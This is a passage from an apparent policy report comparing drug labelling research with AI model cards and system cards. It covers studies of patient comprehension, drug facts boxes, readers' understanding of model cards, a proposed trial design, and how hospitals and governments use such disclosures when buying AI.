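Outside checks have other drawbacks. AISI's incident happened during a test meant to uncover risks, so evaluators who loosen a model's safeguards need secure systems of their own. Companies may also restrict what a checker sees or choose a sympathetic one. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits, numerical thresholds, and clear rules about who makes decisions.

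Fully investigating every release would be slow and expensive, and most model cards on Hugging Face describe models too minor to justify it. For frontier models, randomly checking a few important claims would cost far less. The checker would need access to the underlying records, freedom to choose the claims, and the right to publish any errors. Goldacre and colleagues lacked that last right at the journals that rejected their letters.

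## Do patients and doctors understand drug labels?

Many patients misunderstand the instructions on their medicines, and doctors often think the evidence behind a newly approved drug is stronger than it is. People understand a drug better when they see numbers for its benefits and harms alongside those for a comparison group, but researchers have not shown that this makes anyone healthier.

### The sticker on the bottle

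The shortest drug document is the container label, which the pharmacy sticks on the bottle. *Literacy and misunderstanding prescription drug labels* (Davis et al., 2006) tested whether patients understand it. The researchers recruited 395 English-speaking adults from the waiting rooms of three primary care clinics, showed each person five labelled bottles, and asked how they would take each medicine. A correct answer had to include the dose, the timing and the length of treatment (Lin, 2007, *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions*).

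The patients got 374 of the 1,975 answers wrong, or 19%. About half of the wrong answers involved the dose, and more than a quarter involved how often to take the medicine. According to California Healthline's *Patient Safety*, 46.3% of patients misunderstood at least one of the five labels. If the errors had been spread randomly across patients, about 65% would have made at least one, so some patients must have made several. Even among patients with adequate literacy, 37.7% misunderstood at least one label.

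The researchers then tested whether patients could act on an instruction they had understood. The instruction on a bottle of guaifenesin, a cough medicine, was to take two tablets twice daily. Patients who described this correctly then had to count out a day's pills. Among patients with low literacy, more than two thirds could state the instruction, but only about a third could count out the correct four pills. The most common mistake was to count out two. Patient Care Online's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients* gives similar shares but wrongly applies them to all the patients.

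The clinics served mostly poor patients, so the 46.3% is not an estimate for the whole country. MDedge's *Low literacy limits label comprehension* notes that the researchers did not watch anyone take medicine at home. In an editorial, Dean Schillinger pointed out that they also didn't test eyesight or cognitive function, so some errors that seem due to low literacy may have had other causes. He still accepted that many patients can't act on their labels. Patients at an ordinary clinic might do worse than those in the study, because they are likely to be older and take more medicines.

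### Medication Guides and package leaflets

For some drugs with serious risks, American pharmacies also hand out a Medication Guide, a leaflet that the manufacturer writes and the FDA approves. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of rules and templates for patient documents. In one study, researchers examined 185 Medication Guides and rated only one as suitable for patients. The guides averaged 1,923 words and required a reading level of about tenth or eleventh grade. When the researchers tested 449 patients on the content, the average score was 53%. Patients with low literacy scored about 24 points lower.

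Comprehension looks much better when researchers ask people whether they understood than when they test them. In a national survey, 87% of the 3,852 adults who remembered receiving a Medication Guide rated it between "about average" and "very easy" to understand. *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone* (2025), a trial with 311 participants, compared readability ratings with comprehension scores for texts about an abortion drug. Participants rated the FDA's text and a rewritten version about equally readable, but those who got the rewritten version scored 17% higher on comprehension. An AI developer that asks customers whether its documents are clear could therefore miss a serious problem.

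Many readers miss information in drug leaflets because they never find the right passage. In a study of three European package leaflets, people found 75% of the topics they looked for and understood about 90% of what they found, so they both found and understood about 68% of the topics. Simpler sentences would at best have fixed the failures of understanding, which were the smaller part of the problem. People found more of the information in the study's redesigned leaflets, and found it faster.

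A good average score can also hide a dangerous gap in understanding. The FDA tested a label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, on 710 people. Of these, 98% understood that they should give the first dose and 90% understood that they should call emergency services immediately, but only 81% got the whole sequence of checking the person, giving the drug, and calling for help right. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend setting a separate pass mark for each critical message.

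### Why numbers need a comparison group

European leaflets describe side effects with words such as "common" and "rare", which have official numerical definitions. Readers tend to think the risks are much higher than those definitions. In one experiment with 120 patients taking statins, those who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its risk at 34% on average, while those who saw the equivalent number estimated 8%. For "rare", the estimates were 18% and 2%.

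Even an exact number can mislead on its own, because people get headaches and feel tired whether or not they take a drug. Mühlbauer, Prinz and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative package leaflets improve people’s understanding of drug side effects*, tested this using real data on beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, under an invented name. The table shows how many people out of 100 had each symptom.

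| Symptom | Standard leaflet's description | With the drug | Without the drug | Extra cases due to the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood sugar | Very common | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Slow heart rate | Common | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Anaemia | Common | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Depression | Common | 9 | 12 | 0 |

The drug accounts for only three of the 16 cases of high blood sugar, but the standard leaflet gives the impression that the drug often causes it. The leaflet also lists depression as a side effect, although depression was less common among people who took the drug.

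The researchers randomly gave 397 German adults either the standard leaflet or one of three alternatives that included the comparison. For the two symptoms that the drug really caused, 2–3% of people with the standard leaflet could tell how many cases were due to the drug, compared with 55–82% of those with an alternative. The standard leaflet leaves out the information needed to answer, while the alternatives gave the numbers and also stated the answer in words, so the gap is not a fair measure of layout. The omission is still a serious fault in the standard leaflet, because patients need this information. The alternatives did less well for depression, where only 21–43% of their readers realised that the drug caused no extra cases.

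Advertisers can also make a benefit look bigger by leaving out the starting risk. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives the example of an advertisement claiming that Lipitor, a statin, "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". Over four years, the risk fell from 2.8% without the drug to 1.5% with it. (The article accidentally swaps the two groups.) The claim is accurate, but the reduction is only 1.3 percentage points, so about 77 people would have to take the drug for four years to prevent one stroke.

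### What a drug facts box contains

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth, designed the drug facts box to avoid these problems. It is a one-page table that gives a drug's benefits and harms in numbers, alongside the numbers for a comparison group. They take the data mainly from the FDA's reviews of the trials that led to approval.

One of their boxes covers Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors can add when an antidepressant alone has not worked well enough. It combines two six-week trials comparing Abilify with a placebo.

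| Outcome | Abilify compared with placebo |
|---|---|
| Average depression score | 3 points better on a 60-point scale |
| Clinically important improvement | 11 more people in every 100 |
| Akathisia, a severe inability to keep still | 21 more people in every 100 (25 against 4) |
| Substantial weight gain | 4 more people in every 100 |

The box also lists rarer dangers, including suicidal thoughts in young adults. Patients can see from the box that Abilify causes severe restlessness in about twice as many people as it substantially helps. Some patients will still want to try the drug, but they would struggle to make this comparison from the other documents. The Medication Guide omitted the benefit, and it listed restlessness alongside headache and nausea without giving the frequency of any of them.

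Somebody has to decide which trials and outcomes go into the table. A box that left out akathisia would make Abilify look much better, even if all its numbers were correct. Schwartz and Woloshin wrote a handbook to make these choices consistent, and in 2007 they had seven FDA reviewers try it out. A facts box for an AI model would need similar rules and a suitable comparison.

### The trials of the box

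In 2009, Schwartz, Woloshin and their colleague H. Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of the box, using questionnaires mailed to adults across the United States. All participants saw advertisements for two drugs. Some also got the drugs' facts boxes, while the others got the standard small-print summary of risks. The trials used real data but invented drug names.

One trial compared two heartburn drugs, one of which clearly worked better. The other compared a statin with a blood thinner for preventing heart attacks. Wiencke reports most of the results in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*.

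| Result | With the box | Without the box |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that one heartburn drug was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Correctly judged how much the statin reduced heart attack risk | 72% | 9% |

Without the box, 65% of people overestimated the statin's benefit at least tenfold. Someone who makes that mistake might accept side effects or costs they would otherwise refuse.

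In the heartburn trial, the box raised the share of people who recognised the better drug by 62 percentage points, but the share who chose it by only 37. With 109 people in the box group and 122 in the other, the true difference in choices is probably between about 25 and 49 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Nearly a third of people with the box still chose the worse drug or neither.

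The trials measured only what people said they would do. Nobody took a drug, talked to a doctor or paid for a prescription, and the researchers did not measure anyone's health. People who return a mailed questionnaire may also read more patiently than people collecting medicine when they are ill. The comparison was with advertisements and their small print, which are designed partly to sell, and a well-written leaflet might have narrowed the gap.

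The box's inventors ran these trials and later held shares in a company that produced such boxes. The German experiment is reassuring because a different team ran it and also found a large benefit from comparative numbers, including when they appeared in two versions of the box.

Schwartz and Woloshin refined the design in later trials with 2,944 people. Percentages alone worked at least as well as percentages combined with frequencies such as "3 in 100", so they simplified the box. They also tested brief explanations of uncertainty. When told that a drug may lower cholesterol without having been shown to prevent heart attacks, 71% of people chose a drug that had reduced heart attacks over one that had only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% of those who weren't told. Explaining that new drugs have unknown risks raised the share who chose an equally effective older drug from 34% to 53%.

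### When more text makes things worse

These short explanations helped, but extra text can distract readers from what they need. *Effects of additional context information in prescription drug information sheets on comprehension* (Kelly, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2012–13 experiment that tested this. The researchers gave 1,119 American adults with rheumatoid arthritis or a related condition a one-page handout about an invented drug. Some versions contained extra sentences explaining why the warnings mattered. For instance, the longer version told readers to call a doctor if they had chills or swollen lymph nodes, then added that they might have a higher chance of lymph node cancer.

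People who got the extra sentences understood less about the side effects. How much less depended on whether they received the handout by post or online, and on whether its layout used full-width boxes or two columns of rounded "bubbles". The figures below are derived from the researchers' statistical model and are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary between people.

| Version of the handout | Estimated effect of the extra sentences |
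|---|---|
| Full-width boxes, by post | −0.54 |
| Full-width boxes, online | −0.22 |
| Bubbles, by post | −0.18 |
| Bubbles, online | +0.14 |

The largest loss would move an average reader from the 50th percentile to roughly the 29th. Kelly and colleagues did not find a clear loss for the bubble layout or online handouts. The extra sentences also had no clear effect on whether people understood the drug's uses and warnings, or could apply what they read, such as working out what to do about a missed dose.

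The experiment shows that well-meant explanations can make a handout harder to understand, and that readers may not notice. People with the longer handout were just as confident that they understood it. The experiment does not prove that adding text always has this effect.

Giving patients extra information can also improve their understanding of one instruction while worsening their understanding of another. In *Comprehensibility of a personalized medication overview compared to usual-care prescription drug labels* (2022), Schackmann, van Dijk and colleagues asked 604 Dutch adults to imagine that they had collected several medicines. Half saw only the container labels, and the other half also saw an overview with pictures and advice. For a Parkinson's drug with complicated instructions, the overview raised the share who gave the right usage advice from 3% to 83%. But it lowered the share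 who knew how often to take the drug, which could matter more to a patient's safety, from 85% to 76%.

Shortening a document also helps only up to a point. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026) compared three lengths of the form that people sign before joining a study. Readers of the medium form answered 79% of the questions correctly, compared with 66% for the long form and 69% for the short one. More than nine in ten people in every group felt well informed, so the researchers had to test them to find out which form worked best.

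Drug regulators have had some success with shorter documents. The experiment with the arthritis handouts also included a group that received a four-page Medication Guide. Yang and colleagues report that people understood both one-page layouts better than the guide but were no better at applying the information.

### What labels don't tell doctors

Doctors rely on the full drug label, whose wording the FDA approves, but labels often omit important doubts about a drug. A 2026 review by Wang, Davis and colleagues, *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, cites a study of new cancer drugs whose labels reported fewer than half of the uncertainties that the FDA's own reviewers considered important. Such uncertainties include whether a benefit will last, how large it is, and whether it applies to patients unlike those in the trials.

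Many misunderstandings arise because companies test drugs on substitute measures. A trial might record how long a cancer drug stops tumours from growing, because waiting to see whether patients live longer would take years. Drugs that delay tumour growth often don't extend survival, though doctors may assume they do. Fewer than a third of the new cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2023 had evidence of longer survival. The labels don't state whether anyone has checked that the substitute measure predicts survival.

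Schwartz and Woloshin give older examples from outside cancer treatment:

- The FDA's review team leader for the sleeping pill Rozerem wrote that its effect was of "marginal clinical significance". The label didn't pass on this doubt.
- FDA medical and statistical reviewers both recommended against approving a higher dose of Aricept, a dementia drug, because it had missed a target for meaningful benefit. The agency approved it, and the label did not mention their objection.
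- The label for Zometa, a drug for high calcium levels in cancer patients, warned that an unapproved higher dose could damage the kidneys. It omitted that deaths in the trials rose from 19% to 33% at that dose.

The FDA's review documents contained the omitted information, and they are public but often run to hundreds of pages. Some of the omissions followed a 2006 FDA suggestion that companies give less detail about a drug's benefits if they were typical of similar drugs or hard to translate into everyday practice. But doctors particularly need to know when a benefit is ordinary or unclear. A regulator's approval can therefore make a label more reliable but still leave it incomplete.

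Surveys cited by Wang and colleagues suggest that doctors often wrongly assume that FDA approval requires strong evidence. The review gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how common this mistake is. Part of the reason may be that approvals have come to rest on fewer trials. The share based on at least two main trials fell from more than 80% in the mid-1990s to about half in 2015–2017, so a doctor who learned what approval meant in the 1990s could easily overestimate the evidence behind a newer drug.

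Incomplete labels probably contribute to this overconfidence, but the surveys can't prove it. Doctors also learn about drugs from journals, treatment guidelines and sales representatives, and many of these sources are biased. Fuller labels would directly help only the doctors who read them. The benefits could spread further because popular medical reference works reprint parts of labels and insurers base coverage decisions on much of the same evidence.

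Doctors and other health professionals also misread side effects, despite their training. In an earlier survey by Mühlbauer's team, over 80% took the frequencies in a standard leaflet to be cases caused by the drug. Adding figures for a placebo group helped them only slightly. The laypeople in the later experiment did much better, perhaps because their leaflets also stated how many extra cases the drug caused. If so, even expert readers may need the conclusion in words as well as the numbers.

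### What happened to the proposals

In 2009, an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended that the agency require the drug facts box in printed advertisements and package inserts. In the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Congress told the FDA to consider the idea. The FDA replied that it needed at least three to five more years to decide. It still does not require the box. In 2026, Wang and colleagues, including Woloshin, were still recommending such formats.

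The FDA proposed mandatory patient labelling in 1980, but the Reagan administration withdrew the rule, according to Citeline's *US Patient Medical Information Rule*. The agency's third attempt at a standard patient document is a one-page sheet called Patient Medication Information, which it formally proposed on 30 May 2023 (Al-Faruque, 2023, *FDA proposes long-awaited patient medication information rule*). According to the FDA's *Medication Guides*, manufacturers would have to write a sheet in a fixed format for every prescription drug that people use outside hospital, and submit it to the agency for approval.

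The rule is not final, though Wang and colleagues write as if it were. In September 2025 the FDA's regulatory agenda listed it among long-term actions rather than rules close to completion. The agency's page, *Patient Medication Information (PMI)*, still describes what the sheet "would" contain, and Yang and colleagues still called it a proposal in October 2026.

Until the FDA finishes the rule, the written information patients receive with many drugs depends on the pharmacy. In one study covered by Yang and colleagues, researchers sent shoppers to 365 pharmacies with prescriptions for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and metformin, a diabetes drug. The shoppers received no written information in 6% of cases. Only 3% of the lisinopril leaflets and 0.3% of the metformin leaflets met at least 80% of the criteria for useful information.

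## Do readers understand model cards and system cards?

Many readers probably don't understand model cards, but few studies have checked. In the most direct test, almost half of 20 analysts could not work out from a standard card what the model did. A non-exhaustive search found no randomised trials of whether people can answer questions correctly from a model card or system card. Most studies either ask people whether they like a document or judge what people write after reading it.

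### What analysts learned from a standard card

For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) recruited 20 people who used machine-learning models at work but had no degree-level training in the subject. The researchers asked them to think aloud as they explored a real Hugging Face card for a sentiment-analysis model, which labels text as positive or negative.

Of those who misunderstood the model, four thought it sorted text in some general way but could not predict its output. Two confused it with the broader model it was built on, one mistook a training dataset for the model, and one gave no answer. Three who got it right said they were not confident. If readers don't know what a model does, they can't judge whether its test results matter to them.

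This card may have been harder than most, because its information was split between a page for the original model and another for the adapted version. Only 20 people took part, so the true share who would misunderstand it could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. But the result fits what ten experts had told the researchers beforehand, when all ten doubted that a non-expert would understand the card or know how to act on it.

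The analysts then saw an interactive card, with plainer wording, definitions, warnings and a box where they could try their own sentences. Eighteen found it easier to read and understand. But everyone saw it second, after a demonstration, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Neither card did much to help people think about safety and ethics. One analyst asked how they were supposed to know which uses were unintended. Another took "bias" to mean a statistical fault rather than discrimination. So a developer could fill in these fields honestly and still not warn some readers.

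### Liking a document and using it well

People's preferences are a poor guide to which document works best. Hugging Face's *User Studies* asked eight people, including engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant, about three card formats. Most found an interactive card by Nazneen Rajani, one of Crisan's co-authors, overwhelming, although the analysts in Crisan's study had mostly liked the interactive card they saw. Both groups were small, and Hugging Face did not test what its participants had learned, so their reactions don't show which format is more informative.

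Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, measured preference and performance. They asked 235 Americans to write two emails, each supporting or opposing an invented AI system in a supermarket. People read a conventional report on the system's risks and benefits for one email, and a short card with similar content about a different system for the other. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

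| Readers | Average rating with the report | Average rating with the card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 58% |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 58% |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 70% |

The public liked the card most but gained least from it, while developers gained most, though about two in five of them did not prefer it. All three groups finished faster with the card. Compliance experts, for example, took about seven and a half minutes instead of ten.

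This is good evidence that a shorter document can help people make an argument, but weaker evidence that they understood what they read. Emails earned higher ratings for covering risks and ways to reduce them. The card listed both side by side, so someone could copy them into an email without understanding them.

Bogucka and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than longer ones, but thought the AI slightly less trustworthy after reading it. If this is generally true, a developer that wants to reassure customers has a reason to publish a document that is harder to understand.

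Newer work still often relies on readers' own opinions. In *PASTA*, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) had 12 practitioners fill in a model-card form, which took 28 minutes on average, and then read a legal compliance report that software generated from their answers. The practitioners found the report easy to understand, but they had just described the system themselves, and a customer would know much less about it.

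### Noticing problems and choosing models

The best evidence that documentation changes what people notice comes from a small randomised experiment on datasheets, which describe training datasets rather than models. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine-learning engineers a task from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour on camera. The 171 sample photographs were deliberately unbalanced, with 71% showing men and 89% showing people who appeared to be white. Eleven of the engineers also received a datasheet.

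The engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes. According to Mishra (2021), all but one of those given a datasheet opened it. Engineers with the datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those without it.

The datasheet stated that the photographs were mostly of white men, so the experiment partly tested whether engineers would read an explicit warning. That is still useful to know, but these engineers had few documents to read, knew that a researcher was watching, and took part in July 2020, when protests over the killing of George Floyd had put race and policing in the news. A busy engineer might miss the same warning on page 150 of a system card.

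In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether reading about a model's risks affects which model people choose. They asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two models for a media company, first after reading short descriptions and again after reading about the models' risks. Each participant did this for two pairs of models, reading the risk sections of the original model cards for one pair and a redesigned report that listed risks and remedies for particular uses for the other.

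Many people changed their choice of model, but the type of document made little difference. Among developers, 76% switched after reading the original cards and 82% after reading the redesigned report, a difference of about two people. Among designers, the figures were 62% and 70%. Everyone also read about a real AI failure just before the second choice, which may have caused much of the switching. The researchers had picked models of similar quality, so no choice was right or wrong.

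Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading about the risks. This could be good if they had been too sure of their first choice. Developers and designers also gave better explanations with the redesigned report and identified more risks.

Even readers who understand model cards may get little help from them in choosing between models, because so many of the risk discussions are copied. Rao and colleagues found that only 14% of about 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face discussed risks, and 96% of those had copied the discussion from another card.

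### Questions that users still ask

Users' questions show what they could not find in the documentation. In *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2025) classified 419 questions from Hugging Face discussion pages. A card that followed the standard template would have answered 42.5% of them. For 22 questions, the model's existing card already contained the answer.

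This suggests that missing information is a bigger problem for these users than overlooked information. But people who misread a card may not realise they have a question, and people who find the answer have no reason to post, so the figures don't show how many readers understand a card.

Most of the questions were practical, with 82 about how to run or use a model, 21 about licences, and 19 about memory or hardware. Only one was about results for combinations of groups, which Mitchell and colleagues made central to the original model card, and none fell under ethical considerations. The people who post on these pages are mainly trying to get a model to work. A patient whose hospital uses the model would have different questions but probably wouldn't ask them there.

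### How hard is a system card to read?

System cards are far longer than any document in these experiments. Anthropic's September 2026 card has at least 210 pages, and its June card has more than 316. At 350 words a page and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, the September card would take about five hours to read and the June card nearly eight. One analyst in Crisan's study expected to lose patience with a model card after 30 to 40 seconds.

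There seem to be no published reading-level scores for these system cards, and such scores could be misleading anyway. The common Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A readability score based on word and sentence length doesn't measure whether readers know the technical terms. The sentence "The model has low recall" has five words and seven syllables, so it scores about 2.9, suitable for an eight- or nine-year-old. Recall here means the share of real cases that a model finds, and several experts told Crisan and colleagues that terms like this confuse even students of machine learning. The short card tested by Bogucka and colleagues scored 11, suitable for readers aged 16 or 17, but that doesn't guarantee that they would understand it.

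The intended audience is also very broad. Hugging Face acknowledged that it is hard for even a model card to serve every kind of reader, and a system card must also support detailed technical review, which explains much of its length. Most other readers will probably rely on the summary. Anthropic's four-page summary from September would take about six minutes to read at the same speed. Because more people are likely to read the summary, a mistake or soft wording there could mislead many more of them than a mistake in the main text.

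### Readers who pass findings on

Developers could reply that ordinary customers don't need to read a system card. Experts, journalists and rival companies can read it and tell everyone else what matters, much as doctors explain drug labels to patients.

People who never open one of these documents can still learn something important from it through other readers. A journalist reported the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers, Reed and colleagues supplied the expert scores missing from Google's report, and Redwood Research publicised Anthropic's training error.

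Readers of a card may also pass information on to colleagues. Eighteen of the 20 analysts in Crisan's study mentioned, without being asked, that the interactive card would help them share information with others. The study did not check whether they later did so at work.

These examples don't show how much of a typical card reaches the people who need it. Campaigners and journalists have good reason to look for broken promises and dangerous behaviour. They have less reason to report that a model makes more mistakes in Portuguese than in English, which could matter far more to a clinic in Lisbon. They can also get things wrong, as Patient Care Online did with the study of pill bottle labels.

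People who work in communications may not find risk documents easy either. In the experiment by Rao and colleagues, developers and designers gave significantly better explanations with the redesigned report, but media professionals, including journalists, did not. The group of media professionals was small, so the experiment may have missed a real benefit.

### A facts box for one test result

A developer could adapt the drug facts box to AI. The box below does this for the HealthBench scores in OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6.

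**How well does GPT-5.6 Sol answer health questions?**

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5, an earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| Average length of an answer | 1,764 characters | 2,313 characters |
| Score after adjusting for length | 57.0 | 56.5 |

**In words:** GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were about a quarter shorter and scored slightly lower. After the adjustment for length, the models were almost level.

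OpenAI ran the test, in which answers earned points for meeting set criteria. A length adjustment lowers scores for models whose answers average more than 2,000 characters and raises them for models whose answers average fewer.

**Not tested:** Whether patients who used the answers made better decisions or became healthier.

The box lets a reader see the lower raw score and the reason for the adjustment without working through a formula. But an average score doesn't show how many answers in 100 contain a dangerous mistake, which a patient would want to know. A model could score 55 by giving mediocre answers every time, or by giving excellent answers to half the questions and terrible answers to the rest. OpenAI would have to publish a count of serious errors, because a better layout can't supply that information.

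The box leaves out the exact size of the adjustment, which an expert would need to check the calculation. It also leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol's better results on HealthBench Professional. Whoever writes such boxes should therefore follow rules about which tests to include, and those rules should be set before the results are known.

### How to test the box

A randomised trial could compare the box with the original system card. The participants should be people who might really choose such a model, such as clinic managers, and the models should have invented names so that brand loyalty doesn't affect the answers. Researchers could randomly give each person one of three documents:

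1. the full system card
2. only the passage that reports the result, with all the information in the box
3. the facts box

Comparing the first two groups would show how much of readers' difficulty comes from finding the passage. Comparing the last two would show whether the box presents the same facts more clearly than the passage does. If the passage left out some of those facts, readers given the box could do better only because it contained more information, as happened in part with the German drug leaflets.

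Everyone would then answer factual questions, such as which model scored higher before the adjustment. At least one question should ask for something the document doesn't report, such as the number of dangerous mistakes, to see whether people recognise that they don't know. Researchers should also record how easy people found the document, but keep those ratings separate from the question scores, as *Explanation Navigator* (2026) did in a 316-person study of AI explanations.

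The trial should also include a choice with a right answer, as *Conversational Explanations* (2025) did when it asked people to pick the most accurate of three models. With the figures in the box, the right choice could depend on the clinic's needs. A clinic that wants the highest unadjusted score should choose GPT-5.5, while one that needs answers averaging under 2,000 characters should choose GPT-5.6 Sol. Randomly assigning each person one of these needs would show whether they can apply the information or just pick the newer model.

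If half the people given the original passage answered a key question correctly, the trial would need about 170 people in each group, or 510 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. That is about twice as many as Bogucka and colleagues recruited. It is still feasible for an online study, although clinic managers would be harder to find than members of the public.

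## Do purchasers and regulators use the documents?

Some purchasers now ask developers for model cards or similar documents, but there is little evidence that the documents change what anyone buys. Regulators have used AI companies' public statements against the companies, but have had to demand private records to find out what the companies did.

### What would count as use

A buyer can download a system card and attach it to the purchase file without reading it. The card matters only if the buyer would have decided differently without it, or if somebody can later hold the developer to what it says. Several kinds of event could show that a card met either condition.

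| Event | What would show that the document mattered |
|---|---|
| Contract term | The contract requires the document or makes one of its claims binding |
| Rejected product | The buyer's records give a bad result or an empty field as the reason |
| Changed deployment | The buyer limits the model to uses that the developer tested |
| Official inquiry | Investigators cite the document when they open the case |
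| Penalty | A court or agency punishes a false or missing statement |

Contract terms that require disclosure documents are the easiest evidence to find, but they are weak evidence because a buyer can demand a document and then ignore it. Rejections based on the documents would be much better evidence, but private buyers rarely publish their reasons for turning a product down, so outsiders will miss some real uses.

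### Hospitals and the 31 source attributes

American hospitals had something close to a compulsory model card for about two years. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

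From January 2025, developers of certified health software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 pieces of information called source attributes. These included who built and paid for the tool, the data it learned from, its known risks, how well it performed, and how the developer would monitor it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says the descriptions had to be in plain language and accessible from within the software. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

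ONC proposed dropping the model card requirement in December 2025. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the agency gave two reasons: nobody had shown that the cards were clinically useful, and the White House wanted less regulation of AI. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule, issued on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as a much smaller change than ONC first planned.

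ONC still decided to abolish both the source attributes and the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, in late December, and the rest on 1 January 2027.

ONC was right that the evidence was thin, but it proposed the change less than a year after the requirement began, which left little time to collect any. Clinical usefulness may also be the wrong test, because a doctor with seconds to decide whether to trust a sepsis alert will rarely read about its training data, while the hospital committee that chose the tool may have had months to do so. To learn whether the attributes were useful, researchers would need to find out whether committees that read them went on to reject or restrict tools. The software could also have recorded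 how often anyone opened the descriptions.

*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the savings for the whole rule, which also removes many requirements unrelated to AI, so the figure doesn't settle the question either.

In a February letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label. The comparison is fair as a description of the contents, but hospitals often can't switch products as easily as shoppers can. They often get their predictive tools from the company that already runs their patient records, and changing supplier is slow and expensive, so even a hospital that disliked what it read might keep the tool.

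### Do hospitals test the models they buy?

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Among the hospitals that used them, 79% got models from their health record supplier, 61% had checked accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias.

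Hospitals that had higher profit margins or belonged to larger systems were more likely to run these checks. The figures are self-reported and predate the source attributes. They also don't show how many hospitals read the developer's documents, because a hospital can test a model without reading them.

Testing a model locally can reveal more than reading its documentation. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model from Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a patient with sepsis than to one without, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76–83%, but the Michigan team found 63%, and the model missed two thirds of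 the patients who had sepsis.

Epic's figures may have been accurate for the hospitals where it tested the model. But a purchaser who trusted them would have expected the model to perform far better in Michigan than it did, because a model's performance can change with the patients and with how staff record their care. A complete and truthful card can help a hospital decide what to test, but it can't replace testing the model locally.

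Hospitals that can't afford their own tests depend most on the developer's documents, so they probably have the most to lose from ONC's decision. Any hospital can still ask for the 31 attributes in its contract, but a small rural hospital has little bargaining power.

### Government purchasers

The US federal government has gone furthest in making documentation part of a purchase. In a December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies buying large language models to obtain at least an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad answers.

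The memo carries out an executive order against what the Trump administration calls "woke AI". Contracts must require models to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the order requires the vendor to pay for taking the model out of service.

These rules give a vendor good reason to hand over a card but less reason to improve it, because a leading developer can send the one it has already published. The strongest penalty is also attached to principles that most system cards cover only briefly. Political bias, for instance, takes up a small part of the 210 pages in Anthropic's September 2026 card. An agency that cares more about cybersecurity would have to write its own terms.

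Local governments have designed their own form for vendors. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, publishes an AI fact sheet on which vendors describe how they trained the system, how well it performs, and when it works badly. Because many governments use the same form, a vendor can fill it out once for all of them, and a small town can ask questions its staff would not have known to ask. The coalition also publishes standard contract terms that purchasers can use to give the answers some legal force.

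A disclosure form works only if the purchase goes through someone who sends it. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and found that the cities often acquired AI outside their usual purchasing process. Some tools were free or cost too little to need competitive bids. Others were new features in software the city already had. A city could therefore collect a fact sheet for every formal AI purchase and still lack information about much of the AI its staff use.

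Cities could close part of this gap by changing their contracts to ask for a new fact sheet whenever a supplier adds AI to an existing product. This would probably matter more than adding another field to the form.

### Companies that buy AI

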